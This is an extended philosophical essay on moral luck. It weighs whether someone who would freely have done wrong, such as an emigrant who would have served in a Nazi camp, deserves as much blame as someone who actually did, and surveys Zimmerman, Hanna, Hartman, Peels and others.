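Adams holds people responsible for a state of mind only if they are responding to information rich enough for them to appreciate, fairly well, the moral significance of what they are responding to. A baby's rage fails this condition, but the contempt a grown man in Buenos Aires feels for Jews would usually meet it. Adams also finds the beliefs of a Hitler Youth graduate reprehensible however he came by them, even if he never has a chance to act on them. So the emigrant may be to blame for contempt he actually feels. But this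 argument doesn't apply to an emigrant who felt no contempt in 1930 and would have learned it from eight years of propaganda.

Hartman uses the case of Jim to argue that having a bad trait isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Jim went from being a good person to a bad one through no fault of his own, and it is hard to believe that he also went from deserving great praise to deserving great blame. Thomson and Rescher can't easily avoid the conclusion that he did, because they don't require people to have acquired their traits voluntarily. Adams seems to face the same difficulty, since Jim remembers everything he knew about other people and now feels malice toward them.

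Richards does have a voluntariness requirement. He holds that people deserve blame for a trait in proportion to how far they voluntarily contributed to it, so Jim deserves none. Hartman asks how the earlier choices that shaped a trait could make someone blameworthy for it:

- If those choices are blameworthy only because they express an earlier trait, then the person must have contributed to that trait too, through still earlier choices. This eventually leads back to a child's first traits, which the child did nothing to acquire, so nobody is ever to blame.
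- If the choices are blameworthy in themselves, then Thomson's first judge is to blame for choosing to take a bribe, and the second judge made no such choice. The two are no longer equally blameworthy.

Richards could treat the earlier choices as a precondition for blame without calling them blameworthy, but Hartman doubts there is any good reason for such a precondition. The precondition would also leave people with little to answer for, because character is hard to change. Hartman's example is the many New Year's resolutions that fail by February.

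### Servility and the officer's guilt

In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Gary Watson distinguishes two ways of holding someone responsible. One is to treat what a person does as an expression of his character, and to judge him cruel, weak or generous. The other is to hold him accountable, which means making demands of him and regarding him as liable to reproach or punishment if he fails to meet them. Accountability exposes people to unwelcome treatment, so fairness requires that they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid it. Judging someone's character doesn't require this. We can call Jim vicious without thinking that anyone may punish him for it. Some of the dispute with Adams may be about which of these to call "blame".

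Hartman thinks that a similar distinction explains why Thomson's judges seem equally blameworthy. In his view, they are equally bad people, and we mistakenly infer that they deserve equal blame. Philosophers make this mistake too. *Moral Luck: vice and culpability* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, points out that Holly Smith treats "more culpable" and "a worse person" as equivalent.

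Suppose the emigrant was servile in 1930 and showed it every week at the office. We would be right to call him servile, and he would have reason to be ashamed of it. But plenty of servile people never do much harm, and a court would convict the officer for what he did to the prisoners, not for his servility. The prisoners can demand that the officer answer for it, but they have no such complaint against the emigrant in Buenos Aires. The officer's guilt also does not depend on how servile he is. Another officer might be just as servile and have hurt far fewer people because he worked in a quieter part of the camp, and we would not find him guilty of the first officer's crimes.

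Blaming people for the trait itself also has a strange result, which Hartman takes from Michael Moore. If someone deserves punishment for his bad character, and his character hasn't changed by the end of his sentence, he deserves the same punishment again. An officer who is as servile as ever after twenty years in prison should probably never wear a uniform again, but he doesn't deserve another twenty years.

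## Blaming people for what they would freely have done

Michael Zimmerman also thinks the emigrant is as much to blame as the officer, but not because the two men have equally bad characters. In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), he argued that people can deserve blame solely because of what they would freely have done in other circumstances. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the emigrant was ready to serve when he boarded the ship or would have become ready only after eight years of propaganda.

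### The truck in Georg's way

Zimmerman separates the scope of a person's responsibility, which is what they are responsible for, from its degree, which is how praiseworthy or blameworthy they are. Hartman illustrates the distinction with Sally, who drives home drunk and swerves. In one version she only hits a curb, and in another she also kills a pedestrian. The death gives Sally one more thing to be responsible for, but according to Zimmerman it doesn't make her more blameworthy, because only luck put a pedestrian in her path.

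He treats the assassins George and Georg in the same way. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. George freely shoots his target, and he is as culpable as we normally take a murderer to be.
2. Georg has made the same plans, but a truck blocks his line of sight and he never fires. If the truck had not been there, he would freely have killed his target.
3. Georg had no control over the truck.
4. How responsible a person is, in degree, cannot depend on what is outside the person's control.
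5. So Georg is exactly as culpable as George.
6. Georg killed nobody, so he is not responsible *for* a killing. His responsibility is smaller than George's in scope but equal in degree.
7. The emigrant would freely have served in the camp, and he had no control over the events that kept him out of it. So he is as culpable as the officer, even though he did nothing, and planned nothing, for which he is to blame.

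The claim about the emigrant is the hardest to accept, because he went abroad on business, whereas Georg at least planned a murder. Zimmerman says that such a person is blameworthy "tout court", meaning blameworthy but not for anything. On his view, the emigrant deserves blame because he would have served, but that isn't a deed he has to answer for. Peels, in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* (2015), accepts the distinction between scope and degree but can't make sense of this part. He argues that someone who is blameworthy for nothing is not blameworthy at all.

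Without the claim about what Georg would have done, we could make the two assassins equal by blaming George less, as if he had only planned a murder and gone home. Hanna points out that the same reasoning would apply to anything a person does, since we can always imagine a counterpart whom luck kept from doing it. Nobody would then be responsible to any degree in virtue of what they do. To avoid this, Zimmerman has to find something about Georg that makes him as bad as a murderer, and what Georg would have done seems to be the only candidate. Hanna calls this strategy the counterfactual gambit.

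Zimmerman separates blameworthiness from character. He allows luck to affect whether someone is admirable or reprehensible, and he allows the act that someone would have committed to be out of character. In an example of Hartman's, Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. Most of his self-worth depends on his job, and if he lost that job, he would go to the nearest casino and freely gamble away his life savings. Nothing in his character determines that he would do this. Thomson and Richards, who blame people for their characters, would have little to hold against Charles, but on Zimmerman's view he is blameworthy because he would freely have made those bets.

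### Timidity and deafness

Zimmerman extends the argument to traits, because people don't choose their upbringing any more than Georg chose the truck. Suppose Tim insults Henry, and Henry walks away because his upbringing made him timid. If it had made him quick-tempered, he would freely have assaulted Tim. Zimmerman concludes that Henry deserves praise for walking away and also blame because he would have assaulted Tim. The same would apply if Henry walked on only because he was deaf and would have hit Tim if he had heard the insult. His deafness would have shielded him from blame only by luck, as the truck shielded Georg.

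This extension covers the businessman whom Germany would have corrupted, but it also covers much stranger cases. Peels imagines a man today who would freely have sacrificed a peasant to the gods if he had been a 15th-century Aztec priest. Unless something excludes that possibility, the man is as blameworthy as a priest who really did it.

Zimmerman grants an exception for traits that a person could not have lacked. If timidity were essential to Henry, he could not have been irascible, so there would be no fact about what he would have done with a different temperament. His luck in being timid would then affect what he deserves, and Zimmerman's view would not be entirely free of moral luck.

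How much this concedes depends on which traits are essential. Nicholas Rescher thought our virtues and vices are, which would make the exception very large. Peels seems right to object that people raised in narrow-minded communities sometimes become open-minded, and that short-tempered people can learn patience, without becoming different people. A person's parents are a better candidate for an essential trait, since some philosophers think nobody could have had different ones. If they are right, that would probably excuse the man who was never an Aztec priest.

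### Green, White and Orange

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), also conclude that would-be wrongdoers can be as blameworthy as actual ones, and they try to explain why this seems wrong. In their example, Green and White are each determined to kill Orange, but Green does it before White arrives. If Green says that White is just as bad, White can reply that they will never know for sure whether he would have done it. Enoch and Marmor find this reply annoying but relevant. They think our reluctance to blame people for what they would have done comes mostly from such doubts.

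Enoch and Marmor support this by observing that people condemn White more readily than they condemn someone who would have collaborated with the Nazis. The closer a person comes to acting, the better our evidence that he would have acted. They argue that if we judged people only for what they do, it should not matter how close they came to acting.

But White intended to murder someone and the would-be collaborator did not, which could explain the difference just as well. Enoch and Marmor reply that it would be easy to construct cases without significant preparations or intentions. They don't construct one, though, and it is hard to see how someone could come close to committing a murder without intending to.

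Enoch and Marmor also separate what people deserve from how we should react to them. Debbie saves a drowning child at the risk of her own life. Edward would have done the same, but he wasn't on the beach. They think that Edward may be just as praiseworthy, but that we have good reasons to celebrate only Debbie. One purpose of public praise is to give others an example to follow, and that requires a story about something a person did. They suggest that Edward would be a little childish to resent this. In the same way, we may have good practical reasons not to reproach the emigrant even if he deserves it.

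This makes equal blame easier to accept but harder to test. If most people would refuse to reproach the emigrant, a defender can attribute this to doubt or practical reasons, so hardly any reaction would count as evidence that the emigrant deserves less blame than the officer.

Enoch and Marmor disagree with Zimmerman about traits. They argue that nobody deserves blame for having a trait he can't change, just as we stop condemning a friend who is always late once we learn that he has tried everything to be on time. They think this also removes any worry about traits that influence what people do. Hanna doesn't see why it would. Nobody blames Georg for the truck either, yet the truck still makes the difference between committing murder and not committing it, and Henry's timidity makes the same kind of difference.

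### Jimmy and the closed restaurant

Hanna tests the gambit by stating the principle behind it, which he calls G, along with a weaker version called G\*:

- **G:** If someone would freely do a certain act in circumstances C, then she is responsible to the same degree as if she had freely done that act in C.
- **G\*:** If someone would freely do a certain act in circumstances C, *and has no control over whether she is in C*, then she is responsible to the same degree as if she had freely done that act in C.

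Hanna's counterexample to G is a man named Jimmy, who has promised his spouse he will stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he makes sure not to. G implies that he is as blameworthy as if he had broken his promise. Hanna thinks Jimmy isn't blameworthy at all for what he would do there, or at most is blameworthy for his weakness, since he noticed it and arranged his day around it to keep his word.

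A defender could give up G and keep G\*. Jimmy controls whether he drives past the restaurant, so G\* doesn't apply to him. But if the McDonald's closes, he no longer controls whether he is in the tempting situation. He would still give in if he were, so G\* implies that the closure makes him as blameworthy as a promise-breaker. Hanna calls this absurd. It also defeats the purpose of the gambit, because a restaurant's closing is the sort of luck that was not supposed to affect what Jimmy deserves.

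G\* also doesn't give the equal verdicts that Zimmerman wants. In a variant of the case, road construction forces a second Jimmy, just as careful as the original, to drive past the restaurant while it is open, and he goes in and breaks his promise. The two men differ only because of the road construction, so by the comparative control principle they are equally blameworthy. G\* can't explain why, since the original Jimmy still controls his route. Hanna concludes that defenders of the gambit must accept G.

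They can still argue that G looks bad only because we have considered one counterfactual about Jimmy and ignored the others. Jimmy would avoid the restaurant if he could, and would give in if he couldn't. If we consider both facts, perhaps he is only as blameworthy as someone who breaks a promise without premeditation. Peels similarly compares Jimmy with a man who knows he will give in and drives past anyway, and says that Jimmy is less blameworthy because he would freely avoid the temptation.

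Hanna answers with a case about praise. This time Jimmy is a racist with a streak of kindness. If he came across someone of another race who was suffering and begging for help, he would help out of real sympathy. He hates this about himself, so he avoids such encounters. If we count everything he would do, he gets some credit for help that he takes care never to give. Hanna thinks he deserves none. Peels, who limits his own theory to blame, suggests that Jimmy is somewhat praiseworthy but that his blame for avoiding people may outweigh this. Jimmy plausibly deserves *some* credit, but it seems to be for the sympathy he actually has, and he would deserve that credit even if there were no fact about whom he would have helped.

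The original Jimmy case is less of a problem for Zimmerman than Hanna suggests. The man whom roadworks sent past the restaurant did his best to keep a small promise and failed, so he isn't very blameworthy, and saying that Jimmy is just as blameworthy isn't shocking. Blaming people for what they would freely have done is much harder to accept when the wrong is serious and the person has no idea that she would commit it.

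### Jenny in utopia

Jenny lives in a stable, idyllic and isolated society. Because life there is so easy, she has never developed the traits that would help her resist a tyranny, and under a regime like the Nazis' she would collaborate. G implies that she is as culpable as a Nazi collaborator. Hanna says Jenny is not, because those circumstances are too unlikely and too far removed from her life.

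He supports this with a claim about what blame involves. When someone is culpable for an act, there were strong reasons not to do it, and she failed to respond to them properly. If Jenny is culpable, then, we should be able to say where she fails to respond to reasons, and there are two places to look:

- She *would* respond badly to reasons under a tyranny. Hanna thinks this is too weak a basis for blame. Jimmy would respond badly too if he were outside the restaurant, but he responds well to his reasons now, by staying away.
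- She responds badly *now*, by remaining a person who would collaborate. Jimmy may have a reason of this sort to work on his weakness, since a lapse of memory could easily take him past the restaurant. Jenny has almost no reason to prepare for a tyranny that she will never see.

Jenny has an excuse for not being a better person, since people can't prepare for every conceivable situation and nothing in her life suggests that she should worry about this one. The emigrant's excuse is weaker, because a German in 1930 had some reason to wonder how he would behave if the Nazis took power. But that reason was perhaps not strong enough to make him as culpable as a camp officer for ignoring the question.

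Hanna admits to some unease about blaming Georg less than George. He attributes it to the fact that Georg was trying to kill someone and luck interfered with his plans. The emigrant and Jenny had no plans for luck to interfere with, and Jimmy planned to keep his promise. This seems right, so our reactions to the two assassins give little support to Zimmerman's claim about the emigrant. Zimmerman can reply that whether a man ever gets a reason to plan a crime is also a matter of luck. That is true, but his case then rests on the comparative control principle alone.

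### Protesting bets that Charles never placed

Thomson's two judges suit Zimmerman's view better than the emigrant does. It is easy to believe that Judge Counterfactual, who was never offered a bribe, deserves as much blame as Judge Actual, because he is already corrupt. Hartman objects that the view also applies to people who are nothing like him. In some very remote circumstances, mild-mannered Sandra would freely organize the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people. In other remote circumstances, Job, a janitor, would have become a chemist and cured cancer. On Zimmerman's view, Sandra is as blameworthy as someone who committed genocide, and Job is as praiseworthy as someone who cured cancer, although neither has done anything comparable.

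Hartman also imagines someone being blamed on this basis. Charles's wife, Jan, learns that he would gamble away their savings if he lost his job, and she resents him for it. If anyone has a right to complain, she does, because the money is hers too and she isn't being a hypocrite. But blame is normally a form of protest. If Paul gossips about Jennifer, by resenting him she challenges the idea, implicit in what he did, that it is acceptable to treat her that way. Charles has not done or intended anything that implies it is acceptable to gamble away the family's savings, and he finds the idea repugnant, so there is nothing in his mind for Jan to protest. Hartman argues that if even Jan can't meaningfully blame Charles, he isn't blameworthy, which contradicts the view that he is.

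A defender of Zimmerman's view might borrow a reply from Enoch and Marmor, who deny that being blameworthy just consists in the appropriateness of other people's reactions. They hold that those reactions are appropriate because the person is blameworthy, and that other considerations can make it pointless or wrong to react. This reply weakens the argument that Zimmerman's view contradicts itself, but it doesn't explain what Charles has done to deserve the resentment that Jan ought to keep to herself.

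Defenders also face a problem if they turn to determinism to guarantee that there are facts about what people would have done. Anyone who blames George in a deterministic world accepts that factors beyond his control can help determine what he deserves. Hartman sees no good reason to accept this kind of luck while rejecting luck in circumstances.

### Adding up what everyone would have done

The emigrant would have served in a camp, but in other situations he might have hidden a family or run into a burning house. Countless counterfactuals like these are true of everyone, some damning and some flattering. Zimmerman acknowledged that his view "opens up the floodgates" for praise as well as blame.

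Read literally, G can contradict itself when a person would freely do different things in different situations. Suppose a woman would freely commit murder in one situation and freely risk her life for a stranger in another. G implies that she is as responsible as if she had committed the murder, and also as responsible as if she had risked her life for the stranger. Both can be true only if she would deserve the same for the murder as for the rescue attempt. In a more sensible version, each thing a person would freely do *contributes* to what she deserves, but then we need a way to combine the contributions.

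If we simply add up the praise and blame a person deserves for what they would freely have done, the totals may be infinite. Hartman argues that there are infinitely many situations in which a person would act freely, so everyone is plausibly both infinitely praiseworthy and infinitely blameworthy. He assumes that praise and blame don't cancel out, but it would not help much if they did, because subtracting one infinite total from another gives no definite answer.

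One might deny that blame adds up at all, a view Peels discusses while defending the distinction between scope and degree. His critics compare blame to weight, where any addition makes the total heavier, but he compares it to excitement, since a person excited about two things needn't be more excited than someone excited about one. If he is right, a long list of things someone would have done need not make him more blameworthy. But a man who freely commits a second murder surely deserves more blame than he did after the first, so the comparison with excitement seems to prove too much.

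An average would avoid infinite totals, but we would have to decide how much weight to give each situation, such as the temptations that Ruth and Paul might have faced. A more serious problem is that everyone might deserve nearly the same. Zimmerman lets traits vary along with circumstances, so the list for George includes what he would do with Georg's upbringing, temperament and opportunities, and the list for Georg includes what he would do with George's. The same applies to George and a saint. If traits and circumstances together settle what people do, any two people's lists match, and the murderer deserves what the saint deserves, apart from differences due to their essential traits.

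If traits and circumstances leave some choices open, people's lists can differ, but most of the differences may even out. Suppose two people each have a 50 percent chance of acting well in each of 10,000 situations, with every outcome independent of the others. Each would act well in about half of the situations, and 19 times out of 20 their rates would differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. Real people would not have the same chances in every situation, but letting their traits vary removes much of the reason to expect one person to do better than another.

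Zimmerman can reply that we don't need totals to compare George with Georg. They would have done the same things, so they deserve the same blame, however long the list of those things is. This works for pairs of people who differ only by luck, but it doesn't explain why George deserves more blame than an ordinary shopkeeper. Zimmerman wants to preserve that judgment, since he judges Georg as blameworthy as George to avoid having to excuse George.

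If what a person actually does is only a tiny part of what counts, then committing a murder or refraining from one hardly affects how blameworthy she is overall, which also weakens a familiar reason to behave well. Hartman, who credits this objection to Mark Anderson, notes that it doesn't apply to Peels, on whose account a person's actual choices can shape what she would do in other situations. But then one lie could change someone's character so that she would also lie in a vast number of other situations, which would make her blameworthy "to a staggering degree". Kosterec (2024), in *On the Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, doesn't see why this is a problem, because we normally do give great weight to what people actually do. However, we don't usually blame someone for one lie as if she had told thousands.

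### What could easily have happened

Peels tries to keep equal blame for Karl, who during the Second World War doesn't know where any Jews are hiding but would give one away if he did, without extending it to people like the man who was never an Aztec priest. On his account, an event is lucky or unlucky for a person only if it meets three conditions:

1. The person has no control over it.
2. It matters to the person.
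3. It actually happens, but it fails to happen in a wide range of nearby possible worlds.

Most accounts of moral luck require only a lack of control. To see what the third condition adds, suppose someone parks her car in the morning and finds it there after work. This isn't normally luck, because people rarely steal cars. It would be luck if ten thieves had set out to steal her car and an illness or a train breakdown had happened to stop each of them.

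Peels then argues that luck affects the scope of blame but not its degree, and that what happens in remote possible worlds has nothing to do with luck. Karl's brother Heinrich happens to know a hiding place and does betray someone. Karl could easily have known one too, so the brothers are equally blameworthy. Alex lives in Australia sixty years later and would have done the same if he had lived in the wartime Netherlands and had a different character. That possibility is remote, so Alex deserves less blame than the brothers, if he deserves any. Peels also holds that Karl, unlike Zimmerman's emigrant, is blameworthy for something, namely being such that he would have betrayed someone if he had known of a hiding place.

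Peels's account gives attractive verdicts about Georg and Jenny. Georg is as blameworthy as George because the truck could easily have passed a minute earlier. Jenny's utopia is nothing like Nazi Germany, so it isn't a matter of luck that she didn't collaborate, and Peels can agree with Hanna that Jenny is less culpable than a collaborator.

But terrible acts are not always remote possibilities. Hartman's Ben would have killed airline employees if his parents had died in a plane crash, and they missed the plane only by luck. Kosterec replies that the account doesn't cover Ben, because an unlucky event has to occur in the actual world and the crash didn't kill his parents. This overlooks Ben's good luck, since his parents missed the plane in the actual world but caught it in most nearby worlds. Karl's ignorance of the hiding place is lucky in the same way, and Peels clearly means the account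 to cover Karl. Kosterec also concedes that a modified version of Ben's story would be a problem for the account.

Kosterec's own counterexample is less convincing. Robert and Rik both shoot at someone. Robert kills his victim and Rik hits a bird, but the example stipulates that neither would have killed anyone in any nearby world. Robert's success is therefore a fluke, so the two should be equally blameworthy, but Kosterec asks what Rik is blameworthy for if he doesn't kill anyone in a nearby world. The obvious answer is that he tried to kill someone. Kosterec points out that Zimmerman would not give this answer, but Peels can.

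The greater difficulty is that people don't control which possibilities are nearby. Suppose Georg had chosen a street where trucks block the view almost all day. In most nearby worlds he would not have had a clear shot either, so by the third condition it wasn't luck that he didn't kill. Peels then has no reason to call him as blameworthy as George, although he made the same plans and was just as serious about them. Both this Georg and the one on the quieter street are to blame for planning a murder, but it is odd that a difference in traffic should make only the second as blameworthy as a murderer.

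The same problem arises for people who planned nothing. Suppose that two women in the same firm would both have given in to Nazi propaganda. The firm sends both to Argentina, the first because of a coin toss and the second under a policy that it settled years earlier and would hardly have changed. The first woman could easily have stayed and become a collaborator, so she is as blameworthy as one, but the second is not, because she could not easily have stayed. Neither woman had any say in the firm's decisions, so under the comparative control principle we should ignore this difference.

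Peels might answer that a world in which propaganda has changed several of a woman's traits is never close. He says that there is no close possible world in which several of his own traits are different. This answer would clear both women of blame today. But he also allows that a world can be close at one time and not later, and the coin could have landed either way on the day the firm tossed it. The first woman might therefore start out as blameworthy as a collaborator and become less so with each year in Buenos Aires.

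Peels recognizes that Jenny couldn't control where she was born, even if her birthplace isn't luck in his sense, and he calls this a separate "problem of control". His solution to this problem no longer depends on how near the other possibilities are. Growing up in Nazi Germany would have given Jenny different beliefs, desires and traits, so nothing she does in her actual life affects what she would do there, and she isn't blameworthy for it. He then imagines a time machine that could take her to Nazi Germany with her present personality. If she would freely commit racist acts on arrival, he thinks she may be as blameworthy as someone who lived there and committed them. He says this would hold even if the government selected only one person in a million to make the trip, so that in nearly every nearby world she stayed at home.

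The time machine therefore draws the line in a different place from the rest of his theory. It separates people who would do wrong as they are now from people who would first have to change, however likely the opportunity was. Georg counts as blameworthy on the busy street as well as the quiet one, but the women in Argentina and the Jenny whom a different upbringing would have corrupted do not. An emigrant who was ready to serve when he sailed also counts as blameworthy, even though he has never loaded a rifle. Hanna would still reject that part of the verdict.

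## Blaming only those who were tested

Hanna and Hartman both defend the ordinary verdict that the officer deserves severe blame and the emigrant doesn't, because only the officer freely worked in a camp. They therefore have to reject the comparative control principle and show that we can do without it.

### What the control principle leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the comparative principle a corollary of the control principle, which would mean that anyone who gives up the first must give up the second. Hanna denies that it is a corollary. The control principle limits what we may assess a person *for*. It lets us blame the officer for working in the camp, because that depended on choices he controlled, and judge the emigrant for whatever he did in Buenos Aires, without requiring the two judgments to match.

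Suppose a school hands out hard and easy exam papers at random and marks each pupil only on their own answers. Every mark depends on something the pupil controlled, so the school respects something like the control principle. But two equally able pupils can get different marks just because they got different papers, which the comparative principle forbids.

Hanna accepts the objection that only luck explains why the officer served in a camp and the emigrant didn't, but points out that the control principle doesn't rule out this kind of luck. The officer didn't control which options he had, but he did control which of them he took. A stronger principle would rule it out, namely that we may assess people only for what depends *entirely* on factors under their control. But the officer's service also depended on the Nazis' coming to power, so under that principle the two men would be equal because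 neither could be blamed.

Zimmerman has written that someone like Georg, whom a truck kept from firing, should not pat himself on the back for avoiding murder by luck. Hanna can accept this. He doesn't think it is to the emigrant's credit that he never served in a camp, only that nothing comparable counts against him. (Hanna actually thinks the control principle is false as well, because he agrees with Adams that people can be responsible for things they don't control. His argument here doesn't depend on that.)

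### Whether this is unfair

The example of the exam papers also shows why the gap bothers people. The school seems to treat its pupils unfairly. According to Hanna, fairness is the only reason philosophers usually give for the comparative principle, apart from its intuitive appeal. He considers several things they might mean by fairness.

They might mean that we apply different standards to the two men. Hanna answers that we judge both by the same standard, under which people deserve blame for what they freely do and not for what they would freely do. This standard would be unfair if it left out something relevant. But the two sides disagree about whether what the emigrant would have done is relevant, and Hanna thinks that cases like Jimmy's and Jenny's suggest it isn't.

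Or they might mean that the emigrant is better off than the officer without deserving to be. Hanna doubts that innocence is a benefit that anyone can distribute, fairly or unfairly. We can hand out praise and blame, but not praiseworthiness and blameworthiness, and it sounds odd to say that a man deserves his culpability. But Hanna may be too quick to doubt that innocence is a benefit, since nearly anyone would rather be the emigrant, and not only to stay out of prison. Still, the officer is guilty because of what he chose to do, so it isn't clear that he has grounds to complain.

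The complaint may instead be about opportunity. Zimmerman once called it unfair that things without free will, living or not, never get the chance to distinguish or disgrace themselves. Hanna replies that a distribution can fail to be fair without being unfair. If you happen to come across a drowning baby and get the chance to be a hero, this does no injustice to people who took another road. The school ought to give its pupils comparable exams, but nobody, except perhaps God, has the job of giving people comparable moral tests.

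Finally, blame can lead to punishment, so luck in circumstances can result in very unequal treatment. Hanna borrows a reply from Robert Nozick, who denied that whatever makes people deserving must itself be deserved "all the way down". It may not be fair that the officer faced a choice the emigrant never faced, but it can still be fair to punish the officer for what he chose.

### Five women and a party

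Hartman is more willing to say that morality is unfair, and he argues that most of his opponents have to say so too. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, compares five women. Two of them drive home drunk from a party, and the other three would have done so if their luck had been different:

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Killer | She drives home drunk, hits a curb and kills a pedestrian |
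| Merely Reckless | She does the same, but nobody is standing on the curb |
| No Start | She gets drunk and gets into her car, but it won't start |
| Works Tonight | Her employer calls her in to work, so she misses the party |
| Scarred Childhood | A drunk driver killed her father, and she never drives drunk |

If luck must never affect how much blame people deserve, all five women deserve the same amount. Hartman thinks this standard is impossible to meet, because a person would have to create herself out of nothing to satisfy it completely. Nobody could then ever deserve blame.

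Many philosophers therefore stop short of this standard, but Hartman argues that fairness doesn't justify where they stop. Zimmerman blames all five equally but makes an exception for luck in essential traits, although people have no more control over those than over their other traits. Peels blames Scarred Childhood less than the others because her history would have had to be very different for her to drive drunk. The remoteness of a possibility may affect whether we call it luck, but it doesn't seem to be relevant to fairness.

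According to Hartman, the most popular position is that Killer and Merely Reckless are equally to blame because they drove in the same way, while the other three are less to blame. This position allows luck in circumstances and character to affect blame, but not luck in results. Hartman suggests that it is fair to blame Merely Reckless more than Works Tonight because Merely Reckless's drunk driving depended on her own free choice and she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. But the pedestrian's death also depended on Killer's free choice, and she had a fair opportunity to avoid it, since anyone can foresee that drunk driving may kill.

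In one respect, luck in results seems fairer than luck in circumstances. Killer could have avoided any risk of killing a pedestrian by not drinking or by arranging another way home. People often can't avoid facing a difficult moral choice, and they don't choose their childhoods.

Hartman's two conditions are only necessary for blame, so they don't prove that Killer deserves more of it than Merely Reckless. But if it isn't unfair to blame Merely Reckless more than Works Tonight, the conditions make it hard to say that it is unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless.

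### Harder tests and larger credit

A more ambitious answer is that moral opportunities are equal. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, holds that people are morally judged by what they will in the circumstances they actually face. He doesn't think the officer is excused by not having caused the rise of Nazism. But he admits that staying innocent was far easier for the man who left Germany, and he considers whether this makes morality unfair. One of his replies is that a harder choice may bring more praise for getting it right and less blame for getting it wrong.

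Philip Swenson (2022) developed this idea into a theory of what he calls expected desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his example of Alice and Claire, who each go for a walk along a river. Alice comes across a drowning child and rescues him. Claire would probably have done the same, but she meets nobody. Suppose that Alice had a 90 percent chance of completing the rescue, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and a 10 percent chance of not rescuing him, which would earn her 90 units of blame. Her expected desert is the average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances:

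0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 9 − 9 = 0

Claire faces no test and earns nothing, so her expected desert is also zero. On this account, the child's presence gave Alice no advantage. She ends up with more credit than Claire only because of how she used her freedom.

Some people never face a morally significant choice and so earn no praise or blame. For everyone's expected desert to be the same, the expected desert from every choice must therefore be zero. If someone has a chance *p* of acting well, the blame for failing must then be *p*/(1 − *p*) times the praise for succeeding. With a 90 percent chance, failing brings nine times as much blame as succeeding brings praise. If a man in Germany had only a 10 percent chance of refusing a post in a camp, he would deserve nine times as much praise for refusing as blame for accepting. The blame could still be severe if the praise for refusing would have been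 enormous.

As stated, the formula doesn't account for why someone is likely to do wrong. Suppose a frightened man and a sadist each have a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they would deserve equal praise for refusing, the formula implies that they would also deserve equal blame for serving, which is hard to believe. We could assign the sadist more blame only by also assigning him more praise for refusing.

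Alice and Claire also faced different risks, even though their expected desert was equal. Alice had a one in ten chance of ending up with 90 units of blame, and Claire had no chance of that. Hartman, following Linda Zagzebski, objects that people often can't choose how much moral risk to take. A casino that dragged people in off the street and made them bet could not defend itself by saying the odds were fair. Hartman also doubts that praise and blame come in amounts precise enough for such calculations.

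Crisp mentions another way of equalizing opportunities, suggested to him by Ralf Bader, which is to give the best option in each person's option set (the actions open to her) the same moral worth. For a student in Munich, the best option might be joining the White Rose, a group that secretly distributed leaflets against Hitler. For the emigrant in Buenos Aires, it might be helping children at a local school learn to read. Crisp replies that real equality of opportunity would also require equal sacrifice. The Nazis beheaded Hans and Sophie Scholl for their work in the White Rose, whereas the emigrant would give up only a few afternoons to volunteer at the school.

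Dana Nelkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, raises a different objection to Swenson. She points out that people can deserve blame for failing to act even when they don't exercise their agency at all. Suppose a woman looking after a child by the river gets absorbed in a book and never notices him fall in. Another woman is just as absorbed, but the child with her stays on the bank. If only the first is to blame for failing to attempt a rescue, the difference isn't due to anything she chose. Tracing her blame back to when she opened the book doesn't help, because the other woman opened one too. The opportunity itself then makes the difference, contrary to the comparative principle. Nelkin therefore thinks it is better to see Swenson's account as an attempt to remove unfairness than as an attempt to remove luck, and Swenson acknowledges that the choice between these descriptions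 may be a matter of terminology.

### Sneezy, Off-Target and Bulls-Eye

Accepting luck in circumstances may also commit us to accepting luck in results. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, argues for this with three assassins who have made the same plans:

- Sneezy has a sneezing fit at the crucial moment and can't pull the trigger. Otherwise she would freely have fired.
- Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet.
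- Bulls-Eye fires and kills her target.

Luck in circumstances separates Sneezy from Off-Target, and luck in results separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye. Hartman thinks the two comparisons are alike in three ways. The women in each pair do, or would do, the same thing and differ because of luck. Their actual states of mind are nearly identical. And in each pair, one woman's free choice leads to something that doesn't happen in the other's case. Off-Target's choice leads to an attempted murder, and Bulls-Eye's leads to a death. Given these similarities, if Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, that is evidence that Bulls-Eye is more to blame than Off-Target.

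A natural reply is that Off-Target and Bulls-Eye performed the same free act, while Sneezy performed no such act. Hartman answers that this assumes people who perform the same free act must be equally blameworthy, which believers in luck in results deny. Crisp defends drawing the line there by arguing that only the will is subject to the relevant kind of control. Even the movement of a finger on a trigger is partly a matter of luck, since sudden paralysis could prevent it. On his view, Sneezy is as bad a person as the other two, but we can't blame her for willing a killing, because she never willed one. Hartman would presumably say that this again assumes that only what we control can affect how much blame we deserve.

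The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three further replies:

- Eduardo Rivera-López (2016) proposes that we accept moral luck only where we need it in order to hold people responsible at all. We need it for circumstances, because everyone acts in circumstances they didn't choose, but we don't need it for results. Hartman thinks this proposal begs the question unless Rivera-López can defend it further.
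- Nelkin (2019) denies that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy. Luck in circumstances can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them.
- Anna Nyman (2022) argues that the analogy between the two pairs is too weak to support Hartman's conclusion.

Nelkin's reply seems the most damaging. It is much easier to believe that luck affects blame when we compare the emigrant with the officer than when we compare Off-Target with Bulls-Eye. The emigrant had no plan to serve in a camp, whereas Off-Target had the same plan as Bulls-Eye and carried out her part of it. So someone can blame the officer more than the emigrant and still think that a bird makes no difference to how much blame an assassin deserves.

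### Whether the emigrant may blame the officer

Even if the officer is to blame and the emigrant isn't, it may still seem wrong for the emigrant to denounce him. Philosophers call a person's entitlement to blame someone their standing to blame, and people can lack it even when the other person is guilty. For example, a habitual liar has little standing to reproach others for lying.

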